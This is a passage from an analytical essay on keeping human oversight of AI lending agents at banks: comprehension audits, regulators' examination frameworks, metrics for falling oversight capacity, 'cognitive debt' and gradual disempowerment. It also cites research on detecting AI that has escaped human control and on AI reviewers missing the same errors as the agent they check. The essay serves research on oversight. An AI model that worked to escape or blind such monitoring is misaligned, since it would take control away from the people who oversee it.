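Agents are still supervised despite the exclusion. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still meet existing expectations on risk management and the other regulations that govern what they do with AI outputs. The OCC (2026) has a separate framework for examiners assessing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents and credit decisions. Its components include human control, testing and independent challenge. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*,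 reports that state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

An examiner could use such a framework to ask who approves the agent's decisions and how. The examiner would also have to show that person a few files and ask questions about them to learn whether they understand the decisions.

### Licences, certificates and signatures

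Nuclear power has had a much stricter system for decades. Bodkin and colleagues cite the US licensing rules for reactor operators, who must pass a written examination and a practical operating test to get a licence. To check that they still understand the plant, the regulator requires another operating test every year and another written examination at least every two years.

A bank could copy the regular retesting but not all of the examination's content, because nobody can derive an agent's behaviour from its code in the way that engineers can explain a reactor's. The examination would have to concentrate on the policy, the agent's tested behaviour and its known failures. An agent can also change much faster than a reactor, so the bank would have to retest people after major updates as well as at fixed intervals.

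Other systems of assurance do not test people's understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that auditors for the standard check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work. They also mention the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies to certify their financial reports. Having to sign gives executives a reason to ask questions, but no examiner tests whether they understood the answers.

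### Cost and last-minute study

Bodkin and colleagues have planned a pilot of 22 audits at an AI laboratory. The pilot would have no power to halt anything, and two external auditors would work on it full-time for three months. The researchers estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, excluding onboarding and system access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. At that rate, 17 audits a quarter would require about one and a half full-time auditors.

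This is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing, but Bodkin and colleagues accept that scarce expertise may make the method hard to use more widely. A bank's lending rule should be quicker to study than an AI training method. The pauses could cost more than the audits, but the pilot doesn't include any pauses, so it won't measure their cost.

The people running a project may also see every hour of examination as a delay. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agent developers mostly judge success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. Lin and colleagues reply that light checks, focused on unusual or high-stakes cases, are often enough. But they warn that staff who answer the same prompts every day start giving stock responses, and that staff who face too many checks find ways round them. Staff will do both if their organisation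 rewards only output.

Candidates might cram for an audit, which Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent with short notice, follow-up questions and a search for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. Such evidence is weaker than it used to be, since an AI can write convincing notes at the time of approval. Short notice is the better protection, because someone who studies the February rule for two days may understand it by the meeting but can't also learn every other rule the auditors might have picked. If random audits lead people to keep up with all their work, the audits have succeeded.

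Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make staff feel accountable and so check more, but this is uncertain because the aviation experiments on accountability had mixed results.

### Blame

A person who has to answer for an AI system can be blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Lin and colleagues warn that an organisation may keep a human in the loop mainly to have someone to blame.

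Bodkin and colleagues reply that responsibility in their audits is collective, that companies may not discipline people or mark them down for a poor result, and that the consequences fall on the project. They add that technical staff are supposed to understand and control what they build. This last point is more convincing for engineers than for the head of lending, who may have been given the agent by another department, along with a target for how many limits to review. A rule against retaliation also can't stop colleagues from resenting the person whose answer delayed a launch.

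A Personal Understanding Statement carries a greater risk of this kind because it concerns one named individual. After a scandal, a bank's lawyers could produce it as proof that the head of lending claimed to understand. It protects that person only if they can safely answer "insufficient", so the bank must be willing to postpone a decision or give it to someone else, and must have done so at least occasionally. If nobody at the bank has ever given that answer, the board should be suspicious.

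### Auditors who go easy

Internal auditors may face pressure to approve a release that managers have already scheduled. External auditors may depend on the company for fees or access to its models. Bodkin and colleagues recommend outside auditors the company can't choose, rotation between teams, and a review board that looks for signs of slipping standards. They concede that the field is small and has few customers, and that its firms rely mainly on voluntary cooperation from the companies they assess. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's recent study.

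Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent assessors access similar to an employee's. Neither promise includes testing what staff understand, although the same assessors could do it.

Even honest auditors may grade unreliably. The pilot would count as successful on this point if two auditors, grading separately, agreed on at least 90% of their topic ratings. But if each auditor passes 95% of topics, two who graded at random at that rate would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The pilot should therefore also report a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, and focus on how often the auditors agree about gaps.

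If the pilot finds few gaps, that could mean the staff understand their work or the audits don't detect ignorance, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot can't show which. To help distinguish them, the laboratory could include a few people who had only read the documentation for a contribution, without telling the auditors who they were. If the auditors passed most of these people, the audits would not be measuring understanding very well.

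### Whether people need to understand at all

A more fundamental objection is that comprehension is the wrong thing to require. If the agent sets better limits than the bank's lenders did, customers benefit whether or not the head of lending can explain why. People trust medicines and aircraft based on test results, without understanding how they work. Human reviewers also make mistakes, including overriding good decisions.

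Lin and colleagues reply that good average results don't remove the need for people who can handle rare but serious failures. A more reliable AI makes such people scarcer, because staff get less practice. How much weight this argument deserves depends on the decision. If the agent wrongly cuts one customer's limit, she can complain and the bank can restore it within a day, so checking results may be enough. If the February rule is wrong about parental leave, the agent will make the same mistake with thousands of customers before the loss figures show anything, since unfairly cutting a reliable customer's limit doesn't cause a default. Someone who understands the rule could see the problem in advance.

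Results also can't settle what the bank should be aiming for, such as how to weigh fewer defaults against fair treatment of customers.

The other alternative is to have AI check AI. It can read everything, which no human department can, and it doesn't get tired. Some researchers want to automate AI research completely, without human inspection, though Bodkin and colleagues note that the ones they cite still regard safety as an unsolved problem. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until someone makes a strong, evidence-based case that a system is safe without it. Until then, they regard AI review as an aid to human oversight, not a replacement. Language models asked to predict other models' outputs appear to share many of those models' mistakes, so a reviewer built on the same model as the agent might accept the same bad reason for a cut.

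That evidence doesn't show that a human who understands the agent would do better, and the answer may change as AI reviewers improve. A large bank could test this on its own decisions by introducing comprehension audits in half of its lending teams, chosen at random, and spending the same amount on a second AI reviewer from a different developer for the other half. Outside lenders would examine a random sample of decisions from both groups and count the serious mistakes that had reached customers. If the teams with the AI reviewer made fewer, including in the months after a change in policy or in the economy, the case for requiring managers to understand these decisions would be much weaker.

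## Early signs that oversight capacity is falling

An experiment comparing audits with AI reviewers could finish in a year or two, but oversight capacity may decline over ten years. Tracking it for that long requires measurements that stay comparable while the staff, the customers and the agent all change. Knowing which measurements tend to change first also helps, since rebuilding understanding may take longer than losing it.

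### How many tests a trend requires

Suppose the bank tests its lenders every quarter. In each test, one lender has to show comprehension of a recent decision, and either passes or fails. If the pass rate drops from 80% to 70%, the formula used earlier for colonoscopy gives the number of tests the bank needs in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at the usual two-sided 5% level:

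*n* = 7.84 × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

Detecting a drop to 60% would take only about 80 tests a quarter, but detecting a drop to 75% would take about 1,090. A department of 30 lenders could complete 290 tests a quarter if each lender took about ten. A head of lending who took 12 a quarter would need six years to complete 290, so these tests can track a trend for a department but not for one manager.

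If understanding declines slowly, the bank can fit a straight line through the results from every quarter instead of comparing two quarters. Detecting a steady fall from 80% to 70% over eight quarters takes about 170 tests a quarter, but the bank has to wait two years for the answer.

These figures are for independent tests, but results from the same bank tend to be alike, as do results from patients of the same endoscopist. If differences between banks account for 5% of the variation, 300 tests, with 15 at each of 20 banks, give about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.05) = 176 independent ones. Adding banks would help more than adding tests at each bank.

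### Changing questions and changing staff

Reusing questions invites rehearsal, and new ones may differ in difficulty. The bank can get round both problems by writing two sets, A and B. In spring, a random half of the lenders take set A and the others take set B, and in autumn they swap. If the spring averages are 80% on A and 70% on B, set B is probably harder, because the two halves should be equally able. Each lender still sees only new questions, and the department's average covers both sets in both seasons. (Lenders may still tell each other what was in them.)

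An update to the agent can change the right answers to test questions. If the old version treated a blank income field as zero and the new one refers the case to a human, a question about blank fields no longer tests the same thing. After every update, the examiner has to rerun the old cases and exclude from the comparison any whose results have changed.

The decisions also need to come from a complete list. An examiner who draws them from the approval queue will miss any that the agent carries out alone. If the bank starts letting the agent make small cuts without approval, the pass rate will no longer cover them. The rate could even rise, because lenders would have more time for the cases still in the queue.

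Staff turnover can change the average score even if nobody's understanding changes. Suppose 30 lenders average 80%. Six of them, who average 95%, retire and are replaced by six newcomers who average 55%. The remaining 24 still average 76.25%, so the new average is (24 × 76.25 + 6 × 55) ÷ 30 = 72%. The bank should report both the average for everyone, which describes its present capacity, and the change among people who took both rounds, which would show any deskilling. The second figure can also be biased, because struggling lenders may be more likely to leave.

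### How a growing share of AI decisions lowers the average

The average also depends on how many decisions involve AI. Suppose people understand 90% of the decisions they make themselves and 50% of the AI-mediated ones, and neither rate changes:

| Share of decisions that are AI-mediated | Human-made and understood | AI-mediated and understood | All decisions understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% × 0.9 = 72% | 20% × 0.5 = 10% | 82% |
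| 60% | 40% × 0.9 = 36% | 60% × 0.5 = 30% | 66% |

The average falls by 16 points, although people understand each kind of decision as well as before. It can fall even when their understanding improves. If training raised the rate for AI-mediated decisions from 50% to 60%, the average in the second row would be 36% + 36% = 72%, still ten points below where it started, and a board that saw only the averages might cancel training that worked.

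The bank can check whether its lenders' skills have changed by recalculating the second average with the AI share held at 20%. This gives 82% again without the training and 84% with it. The fall to 66% still matters, because the share of decisions that nobody adequately understands has risen from 18% to 34%, and the lenders' steady skills don't help a customer whose limit falls for a reason nobody can explain.

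In practice the two rates probably won't stay constant. If the bank gives the agent the easiest cases first, lenders will be left with harder ones, and their pass rate on human-made decisions will drop even if they have lost no skill. Similarly, an industry's average can fall without any firm changing if firms whose managers understand less grow faster than their rivals.

### Five measures from AI research

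Measuring pass rates requires somebody to run tests. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that automate AI research, and five of these are closely related to oversight and don't require testing anyone. The paper doesn't rank the five by how early each would change as oversight capacity falls, but the way each works suggests an order.

A permission list records which actions an agent may take and what human approval each one needs. The list should change before the work does, because the bank has to permit the agent to make small cuts alone before the agent makes any. Chan and colleagues consider such lists fairly easy to compile, because companies must already decide what to permit. But practice may differ from the written rules if managers grant exceptions easily or approve requests without checking them. Wider permissions aren't necessarily a bad sign if the agent has become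 more reliable.

The next indicator to change is probably the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to the form that people already sign for a major decision, with questions such as whether AI produced the options, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. The head of lending could answer these questions about the February rule in a minute. But people may understate the AI's part to protect their reputations.

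Time spent on oversight shows how people respond to the extra AI work. Chan and colleagues imagine software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, such as writing code or reviewing an agent's output. It would miss mental effort and any thinking done away from the computer, and staff might object to it. Fewer hours of oversight could also result from better tools.

Headcount and seniority will probably change later than other signs. Losing experienced people reduces a company's capacity to review decisions, but companies also cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI. A stable headcount is weak evidence that oversight capacity is intact because, as Chan and colleagues point out, headcount could stay high, or even rise, for as long as some essential task still needs people.

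Of the five signs, defects found after a decision appear last, because someone has to discover them. Chan and colleagues propose that companies take a random sample of AI-generated work and record what review each piece had, how much AI helped with that review, when any defect appeared and how serious it was. Comparing pieces that had the same level of review avoids blaming reviewers for defects that result from a decision to review less.

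Even then, a rise in defects can have two causes:

| Per 1,000 decisions with full review | Spring | Autumn, if reviewers catch less | Autumn, if the agent errs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Errors after review | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Share caught | 80% | 50% | 80% |

The two autumn columns show the same number of errors reaching customers and differ only in the number of errors before review. Outside lenders could provide that second number by checking a random sample before it enters the queue.

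These metrics are proposals, and Chan and colleagues warn that many measure automation that has already happened. A rise in AI's role in major decisions would be more worrying if defects were rising too.

### Performance when the AI is off

A more direct sign is how long a department takes to work properly again after losing its AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. This is a harder test than timing a shutdown, because an organisation may be able to stop an agent in a minute and still have nobody who can do its work.

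The bank could have lenders do a random tenth of its credit-limit reviews without the agent for two weeks each year. It would first set a standard, such as 15 files per lender per day with serious mistakes in no more than 5% of them. Recovery time is the number of working days until the lenders meet it. Without the accuracy requirement, they could meet the standard quickly by approving everything. If recovery time rises from three days to nine in a year, something has deteriorated, though it may be the manual software rather than the lenders.

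The evidence on recovery time is indirect. Endsley and Kiris found that operators with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after an expert system failed, but their experiment tested single failures rather than following a department over several years. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss of skill when they went back to working without AI, so a long recovery is not inevitable.

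Scores on tests taken without automation or AI are a better-supported early sign, although none of the research followed managers. Some pilots tested this way navigated poorly even though they still handled their aircraft well, and some studies suggest that doctors detect fewer abnormalities on their own after a period of working with AI.

How often to test depends on how fast people lose ability, and estimates of that vary widely. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes in its simulations that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year through erosion, with a separate 9% a year for skills that fall out of use. At 8% a year, capacity halves in about eight years, so an annual test would give plenty of warning. But the research the paper cites in support includes a skill loss of 10–15% *a month* among people relying on AI. A loss of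 10% a month would halve ability in under seven months and compounds to 72% a year, far above the 2% to 15% a year that the paper tries in its sensitivity analysis. The bank should probably test every quarter at first, then less often if scores hold steady.

### Fewer trainees and no independent explanation

An organisation can be losing its future experts even while it keeps its current ones. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes a process called capability masking. AI produces work that looks as good as a skilled person's, so managers conclude that they no longer need the skill and hire fewer juniors. Output stays up, but the organisation loses its ability to recover when something breaks.

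A fall in the number of junior posts can show that a shortage of experts is coming years before it starts. Suppose a bank needs 12 people who can oversee credit decisions. Each takes five years to train and then stays for ten, so an average of 1.2 trainees must qualify every year. If the bank stops hiring trainees today, those it already has will keep the number of experts at 12 for five years. The number will then fall by 1.2 a year, reaching six a decade from today.

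Rohde's paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure this process. He cites METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what happened supports his claim that people can misjudge what AI has replaced. Junior posts can disappear because of recessions as well as AI. The Polish trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did at least as well without it afterwards, so the kind of training a junior gets may matter more than the number of posts.

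Another possible sign is that only the agent can explain its own decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in government, where people may need more AI to check what AI has done. At the bank, an examiner could draw 50 decisions at random and give a lender an hour to explain each one. The lender could read the customer's records and rerun the agent on altered files, but could not ask any AI for reasons. If lenders can explain 40 of the 50 this year and 25 next year, the bank is becoming dependent on the agent's explanations.

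This sign would probably appear before customers noticed anything, because fluent explanations would still be available for every file. There is little evidence for it beyond remarks by staff at AI companies and the finding that language models make many of the same mistakes.

The table lists the signs roughly from earliest to latest:

| Sign | What it detects | How early | Validated? |
|---|---|---|---|
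| Fewer junior posts | A future shortage of people able to oversee | Years ahead | No, the case rests on argument |
| Wider permissions for agents | More decisions without human review | Before the work changes | No |
| More AI in high-stakes decisions | A growing need for oversight | As the work changes | No |
| Less time spent on oversight | Less review in practice | Soon after the work changes | No |
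| Explanations only from the same AI | Loss of independent understanding | Probably before errors surface | No |
| Lower unaided test scores | Skill that people lost or never gained | Before a failure, if tests are regular | Partly, in pilots and doctors |
| Longer recovery without AI | Inability to take over | Before a failure, if the bank holds drills | Only indirectly |
| Fewer experienced staff | Less capacity to review | Late | No |
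| More defects after the same level of review | Weaker review or a worse agent | Late | It counts real errors, but not understanding |

### A model of cognitive debt

Why might ordinary performance give so little warning? Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, offers a mathematical answer. Each person has cognitive capital, *k*, which is the ability to reason and check work unaided, and cognitive debt, *b*, which is the stock of AI-assisted work that the person could not reproduce, verify or correct. From one period to the next, they change as follows:

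new *k* = (1 − δ)*k* + learning from unaided work + gains from practice

new *b* = (1 + *r*)*b* + new debt from using AI − debt repaid through practice

Here δ is the rate at which unused ability fades, and *r* is the rate at which existing gaps make further gaps more likely. In normal times, a person's output depends on their ability and the quality of the AI, but not on the debt. When the AI fails or meets a problem beyond its range, output falls by an amount proportional to *b*. Two lenders could therefore do equally good work for years but perform very differently during an outage.

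In Meng's simulation, ability shrinks by 4% (δ) and debt grows by 10% (*r*) each period. Without learning, practice or new debt, the ratio of debt to ability grows by about 15% per period (1.10 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.15) and doubles in about five periods.

People also become less cautious during this time. In the model, they judge the risk of failure by how often they have seen one. If someone first expects a 30% chance of failure and lowers that estimate by a tenth after each period without one, the estimate falls to about 10% after ten periods, while the true risk rises with the debt. After a failure, pressure to keep up output can lead people to patch the problem with more AI, which adds to the debt. The bank could check whether reliance on the agent rises or falls in the months after an incident.

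Another result is that the most able people may lose the most, because they gain more from AI and so use it more. If so, the best lenders' scores are worth tracking separately, although high scores also tend to fall through regression to the mean. Meng acknowledges that the result could reverse if AI helps less skilled people more.

The model shows that these dynamics are possible, but it is not evidence that they are happening. Many of its results depend on Meng's assumption that debt grows faster than ability fades. In the model, the risk of a crisis depends on the amount of debt and on how concentrated the AI market is, but not on how good the AI is, so an agent that almost never failed would not lower that risk. Meng also notes that people who understood how the risk built up would not necessarily relax during quiet periods, which is a reason to measure the risk.

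The suggested remedies include regular unaided assessments and a "cognitive reserve" requirement, a minimum ratio of ability to debt modelled on the capital that banks must hold against their loans. A regulator could enforce this ratio only if someone could measure ability and debt in the same units. Meng also treats ability as a single quantity, although a lender may be excellent with salaried customers and poor with the self-employed.

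### Gradual disempowerment

A bank whose lenders lose their skills can perhaps hire others, but not if lenders across the whole economy have lost theirs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that steady improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. People influence these systems partly through voting and consumer choice, and partly because the systems need them as workers, taxpayers and officials. If AI does that work, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people may also become less able to see what the institutions are doing.

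"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests economic, cultural and political metrics. These include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can follow it. The paper does not specify what level of any metric would be dangerous.

A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that competition could erode most people's influence but doubts that everyone would lose power. People would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, so a few owners and officials would more likely hold most of the power. Handing decisions to AI systems might also be wise if they reliably pursue human interests. On that view, a falling human share of decisions is not a harm in itself, and counting AI decisions can't show whether they are good for people.

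Another argument in the reply is that society can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, because it will understand them better by then. This works only if somebody notices the problems. If Meng is right that debt stays hidden until a failure, a slow loss of understanding may go unnoticed, and the time for an easy response could pass while all the output figures look good.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have resisted technologies, organised against them and changed course. That seems a fair criticism of any forecast that extends today's trend in a straight line. It applies less to measuring the trend, since people need to know about a change to resist it.

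Later work on indicators is still preliminary. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and society. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that adoption figures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who has AI write all their code may be achieving exactly what they want. The post proposes prediction tests, self-reports and planted errors. A commenter replies that planted errors would miss failures caused by an organisation's incentives, such as when a manager sees a problem but stays silent for fear of liability.

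Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. If the bank's credit committee replaced two of its five human voters with AI systems, the change would be easy to record. But the measure would stay the same if all five humans kept their votes and always followed the agent's report.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to measure disempowerment in real conversations with AI, and distinguishes it from deference, which may be harmless. Anthropic reports that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing. Users tend to like these conversations at the time but rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on the results, so satisfaction surveys would give poor early warning. The rate could be rising partly because more people now bring personal problems to AI. The findings also concern individual users' chats,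 which may be weak evidence of whether managers understand their organisations.

### Setting a threshold

The forum post *I started with a workplace question* lists thresholds as something researchers still have to develop, but a bank can already decide when to investigate a result.

Suppose a bank's normal pass rate is 80%, and it investigates whenever a quarter's result is below 75%. With 300 tests a quarter, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 20 years, and the bank would catch a real fall to 70% in the first quarter about 97% of the time. With 100 tests a quarter, it would have a false alarm roughly every three years and catch the same fall in the first quarter 84% of the time.

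The bank has to compare each quarter's scores with a fixed baseline. If it compares them only with the previous quarter's, a loss of one point a quarter will never look alarming, but it adds up to 20 points over five years. The bank should also decide beforehand how it will respond to an alarm, for example by suspending new permissions for the agent until scores recover. Otherwise managers can always find a reason to wait for another quarter's figures.

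### When a measure becomes a target

Once their bonuses depend on a figure, managers have a reason to improve it in the easiest way. A department can shorten its permission list by granting exceptions informally, or record AI-mediated decisions as human-made. It can shorten its recovery time by finding out the date of the drill beforehand. It can keep its junior posts but have the juniors only click "approve". The number of known defects is especially easy to reduce, because a department will find fewer if it stops looking for them.

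The bank can make this harder by choosing pairs of measures that should move together. If pass rates rise while outside lenders find more mistakes, the tests have probably leaked or become too easy. If recorded defects fall but customers' complaints don't, someone should check whether the department is still looking for them. As with other proxy metrics, the figures are safer for choosing what to investigate than for setting pay.

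Gaming by whole companies is harder to prevent. Chan and colleagues expect companies to collect most of the data themselves, and warn that they might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies could also define terms differently, and some might count a quick glance as "human review". Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the results or run the surveys to a common standard. Companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders can estimate some figures, such as headcount, from public sources.

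For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI that has escaped human control. They call for independent monitors with steady funding from outside the industry, and want these monitors to watch how people respond to agents as well as what the agents do. Public information reveals little about how people respond, and an outside monitor would need companies to let it test their staff.

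For banks, the supervisor is the natural body to collect the data, since it already handles confidential information. It could give the same altered files to lenders at every bank, keep the questions secret and publish only the overall result. Publishing each bank's score could do harm. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A headline that a bank's managers understand only 66% of its decisions might have a similar effect, especially if readers didn't know that its competitors scored 60%.
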